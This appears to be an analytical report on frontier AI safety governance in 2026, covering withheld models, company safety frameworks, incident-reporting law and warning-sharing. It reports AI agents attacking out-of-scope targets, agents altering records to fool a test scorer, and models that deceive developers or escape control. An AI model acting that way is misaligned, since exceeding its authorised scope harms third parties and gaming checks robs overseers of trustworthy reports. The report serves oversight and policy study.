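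OpenAI has also held back a model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Reuters reports that it was held back because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In this case, a poor control reading was enough to stop a planned release. OpenAI now also requires safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

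On 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work, and also rated it Critical. Organisations that want access must prove their identity and pass a review of their security practices, while individual researchers need an invitation and a physical security key, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI trained the model to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, and based its safety test partly on the Hugging Face incident. Without explicit safety instructions, the model attacked an out-of-scope decoy in 0.07% of tests, compared with 49.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even 0.07% would mean 70 such attacks in 100,000 comparable tasks, so the access rules and monitoring still matter.

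### Whether a warning binds the developer

In 2026, OpenAI was largely free to make its own decisions, and other developers might respond to the same readings differently. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI examined what twelve companies had promised. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and the scores for linking indicators to safeguards were no better.

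| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Show that each pair of thresholds keeps risk within the tolerance | Google DeepMind 50%, OpenAI and Meta 25%, half the companies 10% or less |
| Set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse | No company above 10% |
| Halt development if safeguards fall short | Four companies at 50%, the other eight at 25% or less |

The four companies that scored 50% for halting development all qualified their commitments. xAI, for example, said it "may temporarily" shut a system down. Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not apply if a rival's model could do the same. xAI's draft framework also included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, had exceeded the draft thresholds for cyber ability.

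These ratings measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised. SaferAI also scored the companies against its own model of risk management, which few of them intended to follow. The reviewers still show that better frameworks are feasible, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%.

SaferAI credits OpenAI with a commitment to halt further development at the Critical level, but in August OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet its new controls. It restarted its largest training run four days before it declared Astra Critical. OpenAI argues that the new safeguards were in place by then. That may be a fair reading of the commitment, but OpenAI wrote the rule, ran most of the tests and judged the result.

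Anthropic had changed its rule six months earlier, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) cover the change. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it will no longer pause if it doesn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The stated concern is falling behind. The policy that SaferAI rated had already used similar reasoning. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival had released an equally dangerous model without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

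This argument has some force for misuse but is much weaker for accidents, because a rival's reckless training run doesn't make Anthropic's own agents any less likely to escape. A policy could treat the two separately and keep an unconditional pause for accidents. The new condition also makes the response harder to predict, because outsiders can't check whether a developer has a "significant lead" as easily as they can check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

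### How a warning reaches someone who can act

Within a company, a warning has to get from the person who sees it to someone who can stop the work. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. SaferAI found that independent risk executives are rare, with a median score of 0% for having one. Campos and colleagues recommend giving each risk a named owner and having a separate executive challenge that person's decisions, because managers tend to pass good news upward and filter out the bad.

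Governments need a different kind of rule, one for deciding which incidents deserve attention. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, and tests them on ten cases. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the case is within scope. Three events then call for escalation even if no one has been harmed: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. For other cases, the assessor considers whether the incident is part of a pattern, whether it was a near miss, how severe the harm is, and whether the harm could spread across borders or be irreversible.

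The criteria classified five of the ten cases as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". They worked best for sudden, serious events such as the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. In one troubling discarded case, OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities. The case was discarded because AI was not a cause of the attack. That is consistent with the criteria, but it means an early-warning system would leave out a warning that an AI company was unusually well placed to give.

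Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with the law as it stood in April 2026. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers their internal use of models, and to report "critical safety incidents". It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework.

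The reporting duties mostly begin after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. All four kinds of serious incident in the EU law also require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues found one trigger that applies earlier, the SB 53 rule on models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. Even this rule is open to dispute, because OpenAI's agents seem to have altered their records to fool a test scorer, which may not count as deceiving the developer. A metric that crosses its early-warning threshold isn't an incident under these definitions.

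Small harms can also add up without triggering a report. SB 53 refers to a single incident, and its main thresholds are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A hundred related attacks that each cost $20 million would do $2 billion of damage, but none would reach the threshold. By contrast, EU rules for banks and other financial firms require them to combine computer failures that share a cause. For ongoing harms, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses rise above an agreed level.

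The Californian fine also gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards can argue that it never broke its promise, which is harder to do if it promised to keep successful attacks on those safeguards below 1%. SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Lawmakers could remove much of this incentive by requiring every framework to include numerical thresholds.

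A more direct route would be a standing group that examines warnings before the law requires a report. In the Oman Observer, the former CISA director proposes a weekly AI risks council of technical leaders from the main American laboratories and senior intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of Chinese and open-weight models, and ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind the signals is. A classified assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. The director thinks the council needs no new agency or law, and points to a group that CISA set up to bring rival technology companies together on cyber defence.

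The strongest part of the proposal is the single accountable official, because when a warning goes to everybody, it can easily happen that nobody acts on it. Asking for the worst plausible story every week would produce many false alarms, so the official should usually respond with a small step, such as another test. The council would also depend on what companies told it. It could have met twice between OpenAI's alert of 27 June and the break-in of 11 July, but OpenAI would probably not have mentioned the alert, because staff had already dismissed it. Without a law requiring disclosure, a company could also withhold something it did understand.

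### Sharing warnings without giving away too much

Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry". Developers can see most dangerous events before any harm follows but have the least incentive to report them, while the people who could judge the harm can't see the events. This is a good argument for making reports compulsory. Anthropic found its own three break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, which is direct evidence that sharing works.

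Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone make another model escape, and test results may reveal research that a rival could copy. Other reasons mainly serve the company, such as protecting its share price or avoiding an investigation. Outsiders have difficulty telling the two kinds apart. Companies can also benefit commercially from publicizing a danger, because a warning that a model may be dangerously good at hacking advertises how capable it is. Outside testing can help show whether a company has played down or exaggerated a danger.

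What a company should reveal depends on who needs to act. Astra used two previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can fix them before criminals learn the details. The public announcement of 7 August gave no test scores, but it named the threshold, the model and the new controls, which was enough for other companies to know they should prepare. Regulators need more information than maintainers or other companies do, including the logs and the tests that failed.

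Aviation encourages people to report near misses by investigating them without assigning blame. AI regulators could adopt part of that approach by reducing penalties for companies that report incidents quickly, but not for those that hide them. They would also have to decide how to pass the warnings on. The proposed council's assessments would be classified, so a hospital or a small firm with unpatched software couldn't read them. Each assessment would need a public version listing what such organisations should fix and by when, even if it omits how the government found out.
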